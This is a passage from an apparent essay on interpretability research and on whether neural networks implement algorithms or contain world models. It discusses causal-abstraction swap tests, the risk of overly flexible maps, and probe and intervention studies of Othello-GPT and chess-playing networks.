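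Chalmers's solution was to require that states have parts. Each part of the algorithm's state must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, the regions must be able to vary independently, and each must change as the algorithm specifies. Very few systems meet this condition for a complex algorithm, but a system that meets it for one algorithm may also meet it for others. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* examines whether any theory of implementation can avoid this.

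Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* is a rejoinder to Chalmers in a dispute about whether running the right program is enough for having a mind. It is puzzling that a mind should depend on transitions that never happen. A claim that a network follows a certain algorithm can depend on such transitions without being puzzling, because people make it partly to predict what the network would do on inputs it hasn't received.

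### Swapping activations between inputs

Researchers can test such counterfactuals directly on an artificial network, since they can set its activations to any values. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops Chalmers's idea using the theory of causal abstraction, which describes when a complicated causal system behaves like a simpler one under interventions.

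One of their examples is an algorithm that takes four binary digits. It checks whether the first digit equals the second and whether the third equals the fourth, and it outputs 1 if the two answers are the same. The algorithm therefore has two intermediate variables, $B_1$ for the first comparison and $B_2$ for the second. A small network does the same task, and the first two units in its first hidden layer are

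$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

Two more units treat $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the same way. The test then goes as follows.

1. Choose a map from activations to the algorithm's variables. Here $B_1$ is 1 when $h_1 = h_2$, which happens exactly when the first two digits are equal.
2. Run the network on a base input, such as 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is 0.
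3. Run it on a source input, such as 1, 0, 0, 0, and record $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$.
4. Run the base input again, but replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with the recorded values. In the algorithm, changing $B_1$ to 0 means that neither pair matches, so the answer should change to 1. The network's answer does.

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy, or swap score for short, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

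Looking inside a network can rule out an algorithm that fits all of its behaviour. Suppose a rival algorithm compares the first digit with the third and the second with the fourth. It gives the same answer as the original on all sixteen inputs, because both output 1 exactly when the number of ones is even. But the inputs 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 1 produce identical activations in the first hidden layer, and the first digit equals the third only in the first input. The network therefore can't be making the rival's first comparison in that layer or any later one.

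However, which model we find in a network can depend on the kind of map we use. Geiger and his co-authors also describe a circuit in which one part, $D_1$, compares the first pair and another, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four digits. The output copies $D_2$, and no part compares the second pair. Yet we can define a new variable that is 1 whenever $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, and it always equals the result of comparing the second pair.

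In these terms, the circuit is a translation of the algorithm with two comparisons. But to change the first comparison while keeping the second fixed, we have to set both $D_1$ and $D_2$, and we get the right value for $D_2$ from the translation. So the two comparisons are combined in the translation, much as the prime-testing was done in the labels.

### What if the map can be as complicated as we like?

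Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task passes the swap test on any network that solves the task, provided there is no limit on the map used in the test. The map is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between inputs, then converts the result back into activations.

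The theorem also assumes that the number of possible inputs is countable, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers, and that some setting of each layer can produce each output. Most importantly, it assumes that every layer has different activations for different inputs. The network with four digits doesn't meet this condition, which is why we could rule out the rival algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet it, if we ignore rounding.

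When activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect recover the input from them and run the algorithm by itself. After a swap, it can then pick activations that make the rest of the network produce the required answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

They therefore trained some maps to test this. The first task was the comparison task again, with lists of four numbers in place of the digits, on a small three-layer network. When the maps could only rotate the activations, the score for the algorithm with two comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, so the comparisons seemed easiest to find in the earlier layers. With a flexible nonlinear map, the score was close to perfect in every layer. The nonlinear maps even scored over 80% on untrained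 networks with random weights.

One algorithm, which copies the first list and then computes the answer in a single step, was harder to fit. Its scores stayed around 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small for this algorithm, because the information about the first list seems to be in the activations.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models, in four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person in the story, and it outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with nonlinear maps the algorithm fitted all four sizes, and it fitted them perfectly when their weights were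 still random.

A random network can't be following the algorithm, so its perfect score must come from the map. A high score with a powerful map therefore provides almost no evidence about a trained network, and the same is true of success with a very powerful probe.

### How many explanations fit one small network?

Even with a simple map, several explanations can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in various ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking for each of the two acceptable combinations separately. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough for the researchers to search for explanations by brute force.

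They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network's units and connections that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they counted the ways to interpret its units as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. The average was about 536, for a total of 45,543. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for each one's gates in the network. They found 159 places where an algorithm achieved a perfect swap score, and each algorithm did so in at least one of them.

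These totals somewhat overstate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different places, and some of the circuits may differ only by a redundant unit. Someone asking whether a network has a certain intermediate variable may not care where it is. But the perfect scores for two different algorithms can't be dismissed this way, because the algorithms use different intermediate variables.

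Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect location, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates. This fits Zhang and colleagues' argument that many tasks favour shared hidden variables, although four gates are far too few to test their theorem.

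These networks are all tiny, and nobody can search a language model exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues also tried a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be combined with each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

Méloux and colleagues say that somebody who only wants to predict or control a network could use whichever description of it is convenient. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This approach can't decide between the model reading and the inference reading, because that depends on which intermediate variables the network really has.

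### Limits on the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Many researchers think that networks represent information linearly, as directions in the space of activations, so it makes sense for them to use only rotations or other linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this in the largest Pythia model. The model began to learn the task with the names at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly perfectly at every step, even before training. The score for linear maps followed the model's accuracy much more closely, but it was sometimes higher, so even a linear map may be doing a little of the task.

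*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter limit. Its maps between activations and representations, in both directions, must be linear and can't lengthen any vector, so they can't amplify a tiny difference in the activations into a large one. But any such limit assumes something about how the network stores information, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. A researcher who allows only linear maps could miss a variable that the network uses.

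Linear maps can also find a variable that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". They add one neuron whose activity differs between masculine and feminine subjects. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does.

Let $g$ be the activation of this neuron and $n$ the position along the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates

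$$u = \frac{g+n}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{g-n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose two sentences, one about a man and one about a woman, have the same $n$ but differ by $\Delta$ in $g$. Swapping $u$ from one to the other while keeping $v$ fixed changes $n$ by $\Delta/2$. If $\Delta$ is large enough, the verb changes from "is" to "are". The rotation has combined a neuron that only registers gender with a direction that only controls the verb, so the swap makes it look as though the model uses the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

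Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that standard methods find such spurious variables in real models too, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the swap test is necessary but not sufficient for a variable to be genuine.

A better safeguard may be to check whether the map works on new cases. When the earlier Pythia experiment trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, the swap score was low, as one would expect if the map had memorized facts about particular names. This check resembles Evans's criterion, under which a rule for "k" should carry over from one sentence with "k" to the nine others. Geiger and his co-authors likewise think that questions about implementation and representation are best studied together with generalization and prediction. The check still doesn't guarantee a unique answer. A spurious variable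 like gender could generalize to new sentences too, because the neuron responds to gender in all of them.

### Using a model without mirroring it

So far, the test has been whether changes inside the network have the same effects as changes to the algorithm. We could also test for a world model by checking whether changes inside the network have the same effects as changes in the world. Some models pass this test, such as computer simulations of hurricanes. If we change the air pressure at one point in the simulation, the effects roughly match what would happen in a real hurricane.

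In *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), Abram Demski considered using such a match to translate a network's beliefs. He pointed out that this can fail because running a causal model forwards mirrors the causal structure of the world, but the same model can also be used for inference by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores possible hidden causes through a series of random steps and doesn't mirror that structure.

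Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the grass is wet on 90% of rainy days and on 10% of other days. A forward simulation first draws the weather and then the state of the grass. If somebody then changes the grass variable to "wet", the rain variable doesn't change, and it still rains in 20% of the runs. Likewise, watering a real lawn with a hose doesn't make it rain.

An inference procedure starts with the state of the grass and estimates whether it has rained. It first needs the probability of each combination:

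| | Wet grass | Dry grass |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| No rain | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The procedure keeps a current guess, "rain" or "no rain", and at each step considers switching to the other one. It always switches if the other guess is more probable given the grass. If the other guess is less probable, it switches with a probability equal to the other guess's probability divided by the current guess's. When the grass is wet, it always switches from "no rain" to "rain", but switches back with probability $0.08/0.18 \approx 0.44$. In the long run, it therefore spends $1/(1+0.44)$, or about 69%, of its time on "rain", which is the probability Bayes's rule gives. When the grass is dry, the figure is about 3%.

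Changing the grass variable from "dry" to "wet" therefore raises the estimate of rain from 3% to 69%, although in the world the grass has no effect on whether it rains. The procedure uses the model's three probabilities at every step, but somebody who expected its internal variables to mirror the world would conclude that it has no model of rain and grass. Demski calls this kind of procedure "reasoning" about a model, as opposed to just running it forwards.

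A recognition network trained on the same days would also move from 3% to 69%, and it needn't store any of the three probabilities. So the direction of influence between grass and rain can't distinguish inference with a model from a learned mapping, but changing the model itself can. Suppose a leaky cover now keeps the grass dry on half of all rainy days. Replacing the procedure's stored 0.9 with 0.5 corrects both of its estimates of the chance of rain, to 56% for wet grass and 12% for dry. A one-layer recognition network like the one for the barking dog would need to change both of its weights.

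## What must a definition of "world model" require?

The one-layer recognition network for rain and wet grass stores none of the model's three probabilities, but it computes the chance of rain correctly. Whether it has a world model depends on how strictly we define the term. Li and colleagues proposed a deliberately modest definition that concerns only the representation of a state, and added conditions to exclude trivial cases.

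### Finding a state inside the network

One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera films the living room, and a network turns the picture into commands for the motors. The world $w$ is the real room, and the observation function $\alpha$ turns it into the picture that the network receives. Li and colleagues then cut the network at an internal layer, so that one part, $f_1$, turns the picture into activations, and the other part, $f_2$, turns the activations into commands. The network contains a world model if there are two simple functions, $g$ and $\varphi$, such that

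$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

The modelling function $\varphi$ maps the room directly to a simplified description of it, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. On the left-hand side of the equation, $g$ reads the same position from the activations, so it is a probe. Real networks only need to satisfy the equation approximately, and one that does may still rely partly on rules of thumb.

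If $g$ and $\varphi$ didn't have to be simple, one could pick any $g$, define $\varphi$ as whatever the left-hand side produces, and find a world model in every network. A complicated $g$ could also do the computation itself, like the nonlinear maps that fitted untrained networks. In practice, researchers usually make $g$ linear. Simplicity is harder to define for $\varphi$, because nobody has a mathematical description of something like a living room. Li and colleagues suggest using functions that a person can understand and apply, and admit that this is somewhat vague.

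A definition must require more than good performance. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Their definition is therefore based on the network's internals, unlike the behavioural tests of Vafa and colleagues.

### Learned, emergent and causal

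A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function gets the same description directly from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other, for example, already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which city is the capital of which country, so a network that received these counts and represented geography might not have learned that geography. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that fixed word vectors reproduce much of what probes recover from language models about places and dates.

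A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens provides another example. The state of a pendulum consists of its angle and its speed. The difference between two successive angles gives a good estimate of the speed, and subtraction is linear. Takens showed that something similar holds generally. If a system has $n$ state variables, $2n+1$ successive measurements of a single quantity usually contain a smoothly distorted copy of the entire state. So if a probe found the pendulum's speed in a network's activations, the network might only have passed on the angles it was given.

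It can be hard to tell whether two functions are equally simple, since a linear function of a thousand activations has far more free parameters than a linear function of ten inputs. Li and colleagues suggest a control, based on work by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, that replaces $f_1$ with a random function. If a probe can't recover the description from the random function's output, $f_1$ is probably doing something nontrivial.

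A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function gets it from the output. A network whose task is to judge whether a review is favourable has to represent that somewhere, because it is the answer. Finding it there would not be interesting. (Other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different matter.)

Even a learned and emergent model might not affect the network's output. For example, one group of units could contain the robot's position while $f_2$ uses only the others. Li and colleagues therefore call a model *causal* only if it accounts for some aspect of the output that varies. The unit that tracked whether Amazon reviews were favourable is causal because it controls the tone of the text, though it doesn't determine the next character. A model that determines the whole output is *causally complete*. Li and colleagues think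 this may be achievable for small networks that do modular arithmetic, but don't expect anyone to find a complete world model in ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems, they expect at most *local* models, which work only for certain subjects, such as the stories about beakers.

### A list that meets every condition

The definition covers only states, so none of these conditions concerns what happens next. A network can therefore meet all of them just by mapping evidence to conclusions.

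Consider a night watchman who swipes his card each time he goes through a gate, in either direction. He starts the night outside and uses the gate at most once an hour. A network receives three digits, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, which are 1 for the hours in which he swiped, and a fourth, $x_4$, which is 1 if the night is cold. It has to turn on the heating if he is inside and the night is cold. Its internal layer has five units:

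$$\begin{aligned} z_1 &= \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2 - x_3) \\ z_2 &= \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1 - x_3) \\ z_3 &= \max(0,\, x_3 - x_1 - x_2) \\ z_4 &= \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2) \\ z_5 &= x_4 \end{aligned}$$

The output is $y = \max(0,\, z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4 + z_5 - 1)$. Each of the first four units responds to exactly one record of swipes: a swipe in the first hour only, in the second only, in the third only, or in every hour. These are the four records that leave the watchman inside, so the layer is a list of them.

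The sum of the first four units is 1 when he is inside and 0 when he is outside, so a linear probe can recover where he is, and the result matches what an observer would see. Together, this sum and $z_5$ give a two-part state that specifies where he is and whether it is cold.

- The model is learned. A linear function of the swipes would have to rise from 0 to 1 for a swipe in the first hour, and likewise for one in the second. It would then give 2 for both together, when the right answer is 0.
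- It is emergent. On warm nights the heating stays off wherever he is, so the output doesn't show his location.
- It is causal, and even causally complete, because the output depends only on the two parts of the state. If we overwrite "outside" with "inside" on a cold night, the heating comes on.

But no part of the network represents the rule that a swipe moves the watchman to the other side of the gate. The network has a world model in Li and colleagues' sense, and the inference reading also describes it correctly. So a look-up table can qualify as a world model if its entries feed into a representation of the state that the rest of the network uses.

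### What further condition would separate the readings?

One could require a transition rule. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a generative model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and treats the encoder as a separate component. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) also makes transitions central, as does *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), which defines a world model as a compressed model of "the state transition processes of the physical world". By these standards, the watchman network has an encoder but no world model.

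The definition should also require the network to apply the rule, because its successive states could follow the rule even if it didn't. Suppose we extend the network so that it computes the watchman's location after each hour, using a separate list each time. If all the lists are correct, his location after the third hour will always differ from his location after the second exactly when he swiped in between, though the network only looked up each location. To tell whether a network applies a transition rule, a researcher has to overwrite the location after the second hour. This will change the location after the third hour if the network applies the rule, but not if it uses separate lists. The same component should also handle every hour, since a new component for each step would be another kind of list.

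This condition excludes models of things that don't change, such as a street map. A network can also meet it without having a world model in the weaker sense. Engineers build networks to predict an environment and call them world models, but Li and colleagues note that such a network does not necessarily contain a world model by their definition.

A definition could also require that a world model be able to answer new kinds of query. *Physical AI* (2026) describes world models as compact, queryable descriptions of how an environment can change. For example, a representation for deciding whether a drawer will open can leave out the drawer's texture but has to include the possibility that it is latched. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) similarly base their definition on the tasks that a model must support.

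It is hard to decide which queries are new. We can use the watchman network to find out whether he would be inside if he hadn't swiped in the second hour, because we can change that digit and run the network again. The network can't list the records that are compatible with his being inside, although its weights determine the answer. We could train another network to answer both questions, but it might learn two separate mappings. Success on many unfamiliar kinds of query would make this less plausible, but there is no obvious number of kinds that would be enough to show that the network has a model rather than a collection of mappings.

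The condition closest to the dispute is that the rule and the evidence can be controlled separately. Suppose the watchman must now stay inside once he has entered, and he uses later swipes only to confirm that he is awake. Any swipe then means that he is inside. A system with a transition rule needs only one change, to make a swipe lead to "inside" from either state, while the list needs three new units for the records with exactly two swipes.

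Separate control can also come in degrees. If the rule is part of the input, as when somebody explains the rules of a game to a language model, a large enough mapping from rules and evidence to conclusions could handle every rule in its training data, so the test has to use a rule that training didn't cover. This condition still seems the most useful of those considered here, because it directly tests whether the network has a separate component for the rule.

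### Does a world model include the ability to learn a new one?

It also matters who changes the rule. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, distinguishes the ability to use a representation from the ability to acquire new ones. In Wu's example, two systems have the same accurate table of the connections between six places and the same procedure for searching it. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes that nobody has asked about before. Both then receive reports covering all fifteen possible connections in a different network of six places. One system writes a new table and the other keeps the old one, a difference that no question about the first network could have revealed.

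Acquiring a representation from a description also differs from acquiring it from evidence. Wu describes devices with four features (a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge) and six possible criteria for belonging to a category, such as "trigger and charge". Six well-chosen labelled examples are enough to identify the right criterion. A system could correctly represent any criterion it is told and still have no procedure for working one out from the examples.

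This complicates tests of separate control. If a researcher explains a new rule to a network, or shows it examples, and it carries on as before, it may have no separate rule, or it may have one that it can't replace. The system that keeps its old map would fail this test, but if the researcher edited one connection in its table by hand, every route that depended on that connection would change. A definition of "world model" should therefore require that a researcher can change the rule separately by intervening, even if the system can't change it unaided. Otherwise, a program that had the complete rules of chess but couldn't learn draughts would have no world model of chess.

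Wu applies the distinction to *Does AI Understand the World?*, a 2023 letter by the computer scientist Andrew Ng. Ng thought the Othello work was compelling evidence that language models build world models, and was comfortable saying that they understand the world to some extent. Wu accepts that the Othello network represents the board and uses it to predict moves, but points out that this doesn't show whether the trained network could infer the rules of another game from examples.

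Wu also groups the Othello result with the map and its search procedure, which seems generous. The search procedure provably finds the shortest route on any accurate map, so we can trust its untested answers. The evidence that the Othello network uses a representation of the board isn't a comparable proof, and the watchman network uses its state too.

### Is a world model enough for understanding?

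Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, use a stronger definition than Li and colleagues do, in which a world model tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They argue that even a model that does all this falls short of human understanding, but they don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

Their main example comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of spring-loaded dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone places 641 dominoes in the input section and knocks over the first. The machine tries possible divisors, and a certain row would fall if one of them divided 641. That row stays up. A perfect world model of the dominoes explains each upright domino by the fact that its neighbours didn't fall, but tracking the dominoes doesn't provide the real explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

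Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about proofs, where a person can check every step without seeing why the steps come in that order. They also discuss Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Someone could picture the jumps accurately without knowing that Bohr proposed them to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

An obvious reply is to count "641 is prime" as one of the world model's states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if states can be this abstract, defenders of world models can explain away any failure by adding another state, which makes the idea impossible to refute. This is a reasonable worry about world models as a general theory of understanding, but it has less force for a particular network, where Li and colleagues' criteria make the claim testable. Researchers can check whether a simple probe detects primality in the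 activations, and whether changing what it detects changes the network's predictions.

The domino computer also shows that a system can have the explanation without knowing the rules. A network that had learned to recognize primes could use the fact that explains the outcome to predict immediately which row would fall, without representing how dominoes move. A domino simulator would have the transition rule but not that fact, so requiring more dynamics in the definition doesn't necessarily bring it closer to understanding. Wu's question would remain even for a system with both, because it might still be unable to learn how a different machine works.

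### Should the weak definition stay?

Researchers can already apply Li and colleagues' definition. A network can fail each of its conditions, and testing them doesn't require agreement on what understanding is. Most of the stronger tests also depend on the definition in practice, because researchers must find a state before they can overwrite it and see whether a transition rule responds.

The stronger definitions conflict. The Shanghai team's definition covers only the physical world and requires a model to handle every kind of sensory data, so a flawless Othello simulator wouldn't qualify. *Agentic World Modeling* points out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its pictures look, and a reinforcement learning practitioner by whether it improves performance on a task, which makes their results hard to compare.

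The case against the weak definition is that the term "world model" implies more than the criteria require. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes the mental models behind human understanding as compressed and "simulatable", and as capturing causal structure. A reader with this in mind will expect a network said to have a world model to cope when the rules change, which the watchman network can't do. The definition also counts as a world model something Xing and colleagues would attribute to the encoder. Meeting the definition also doesn't favour the model reading over the inference reading.

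These objections apply only to the name. Researchers could keep the whole checklist, call anything that meets it a state representation, and reserve "world model" for cases where they have also found the rules.

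## What do board-state probes in game-playing networks show?

Much of the evidence about state representations comes from Othello-GPT, a 2022 network that learned to predict legal moves from game transcripts. Researchers have read the board state from its activations, and when they changed the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. They have also looked for the game's rules inside the network, but those results are less clear.

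In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) describes any game of this type by a triple $(B_0, V, U)$, where $B_0$ is the starting board, the validation rule $V$ lists the legal moves on a board, and the update rule $U$ turns a board and a move into the next board.

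Given $B_0$ and $U$, the moves in an Othello transcript determine the board with certainty, whereas a bark only makes a visitor more probable. Tracking the board is therefore inference without uncertainty, and success at it can't show how a network handles incomplete evidence.

Modeling the rules is separate from modeling the board, as the watchman network's list showed. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says Othello-GPT has an internal model of both. To test that claim, we have to ask whether each experiment is about the rules or the board.

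### Reading the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one version of an eight-layer transformer on about 140,000 championship Othello games and another on 20 million generated games of random legal moves. On new games, the championship version's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time and the random-move version's 0.01%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization of transcripts, they trained another network on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time on test sequences it had never seen.

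The first probes were linear. They classified each square as black, white or empty, and got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong after the network's seventh layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25% of the time at every layer, so the probe wasn't powerful enough to work out the board by itself. The very flexible maps that fitted untrained Pythia models would have failed this control.

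Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear. But in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network linearly represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy, while one for black, white and empty reached 75%.

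A little algebra explains the gap. Let $o$ be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black, is then

$$c = o \times t$$

and a linear probe can't multiply two variables. It can recognize the empty squares, but has to guess the colours of the discs. As about half the squares are empty on average, this gives roughly 75%.

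These results concern only the board state, as does the replication by Yuan and Søgaard (2025). They trained seven language models on Othello and, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision.

### Changing the board

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and changed one disc in each. They left the transcript unchanged and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the new board. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the new board with the network's top $N$ predictions, counting legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where the new board could not arise in any legal game, the average fell from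 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty".

So the represented board is causal in the sense that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later defined. The success on impossible boards is also some evidence about the validation rule, since the later layers produce the right moves for positions unlike any in training. But whether a move is legal depends on the lines of discs that start from its square, and most of those lines will have come up in ordinary games, so a network that had learned to recognize each line separately would also pass this test.

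### Chess, and a variable that really is uncertain

Li and colleagues' probes worked less well on the network trained on championship games, with error rates of 9.4% or more. This raised the possibility that only huge sets of random games produce a clear representation of the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the network had seen too few human games. He trained networks to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human chess games. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe of it identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

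Karvonen then picked a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the activations. This raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from about 41% to 92%. Before the edit, the illegal moves were mostly moves of the missing piece. The edit also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

Human games also reflect the players' skill, which the moves don't determine. A probe could tell players with Elo ratings (a measure of chess strength) below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. In games that started after 20 random moves, Karvonen found that adding a direction for high skill to the larger network's activations raised its win rate against a weak chess engine from 16.7% to 43.2%.

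Estimating skill, unlike tracking the board, is inference under uncertainty. It concerns neither the board nor the rules, and it fits both readings, since a recognition network could do it too. (Another chess result, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, is about whether a network considers future moves.)

### Looking for the rules

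Nanda and colleagues came closer to the update rule with a probe for discs that had just flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one disc, the network mostly predicted the moves that would be legal if that disc had kept its old colour. Measured against those moves, it made 0.49 errors per position, compared with 1.69 without the edit. Flipped discs are part of the change from one board to the next, so the network computes something that $U$ also computes. But this doesn't show how the network computes which discs flipped.

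Nanda and colleagues also found that the network doesn't always need the whole board to predict legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, it often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got all 64 squares right. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in this phase, so they suggested that it contains several circuits for predicting legal moves.

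Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined individual neurons. One implements the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the player who just moved. This is a reasonable guess, because the new disc must have trapped something and may well have trapped the discs next to it. If the discs on B4 and C4 weren't trapped, the guess is wrong, and other neurons in later layers have to correct it. The rule applies only to these squares, not to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

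They found something similar for legal moves. There are 1,036 lines of discs that can make a move legal, such as a white disc on B1 and a black one on C1 for black's move to A1. In three of the later layers, they looked for neurons that respond only to lines for a single move. These neurons covered 75% of the 1,036 lines almost perfectly. Including neurons that respond to several moves and allowing more mistakes raised the coverage to 91%. Switching off such a neuron usually made its move less likely, by 1.5% on average, and had almost no effect on other squares. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corner squares, for example, are rarely legal early in the game.

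Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, and got a good fit for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. The network stayed accurate when they replaced such neurons with the fitted trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead. When they switched off the neurons for one line that made a move legal, the move lost more than 99% of its probability in only 7.7% of cases, even with the squares around the centre left out, compared with 0.76% of cases where a different line made the move legal. The trees describe what the neurons do, but other parts of the network usually preserve some of the move's probability when those neurons are switched off.

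These findings favour the inference reading. The network has an intermediate representation of the board, but neither team found a single component for the rule about trapping discs. They found many neurons that each link a particular arrangement of discs to a particular conclusion, which counts as a list by Evans's criterion. However, Lin and colleagues wrote that they couldn't rule out a succinct algorithm alongside the heuristics.

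### Can many local rules make up a model?

A commenter on the analysis argued that fast parallel computation always looks like a collection of unrelated heuristics. Suppose a programmer writes a short loop that checks every square for legal moves. When the program runs, the processor only carries out a long series of local checks, and if it did them all at once, they wouldn't even have an order. An observer without the source code could mistake the program for unrelated heuristics. The commenter proposed asking whether one short description generates all the network's heuristics. If so, they may amount to one algorithm that the network runs in parallel.

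A single rule describes all the lines that make a move legal. From the square being played, in one of the eight directions, there must be one or more of the opponent's discs followed by one of the player's own. On a 64-square board, this rule produces 672 lines along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, or 1,036 in total. The neurons that recognize these lines implement instances of that rule, so it would be unfair to call them a collection of accidental correlations.

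The reply works less well for the way the network reconstructs the board. The A4 neuron doesn't implement the real rule, even for one case, since its output doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4. It applies a heuristic that is often right, and the network reaches the correct board by adding up the outputs of many such heuristics. Another commenter thought the architecture might force this approach. Computing which discs flip now requires knowing who owns them, which depends on earlier flips. But by the layer where the network has finished computing the earlier boards, it is too late to use them for the current one. So the lack of a neat update rule may be due more to the transformer design than to what could be learned from the training data.

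Even the lines for legal moves don't give us separate control. Suppose players could no longer trap discs diagonally. A program that loops over directions would need one change, but someone editing the network by hand would have to find and disable its responses to 364 lines. The short description is in the rule book and in the process that generated the training games, but so far nobody has found it inside the network. Many local rules can therefore make up a model if a model only has to give the right answers on every board, but not in the sense of the model reading.

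### Two sets of rules in one network

Chawla and colleagues trained networks on two games at once, so that the same moves could lead to different boards. In one variant of Othello, a player who traps four discs in a row flips only the first and the last. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board.

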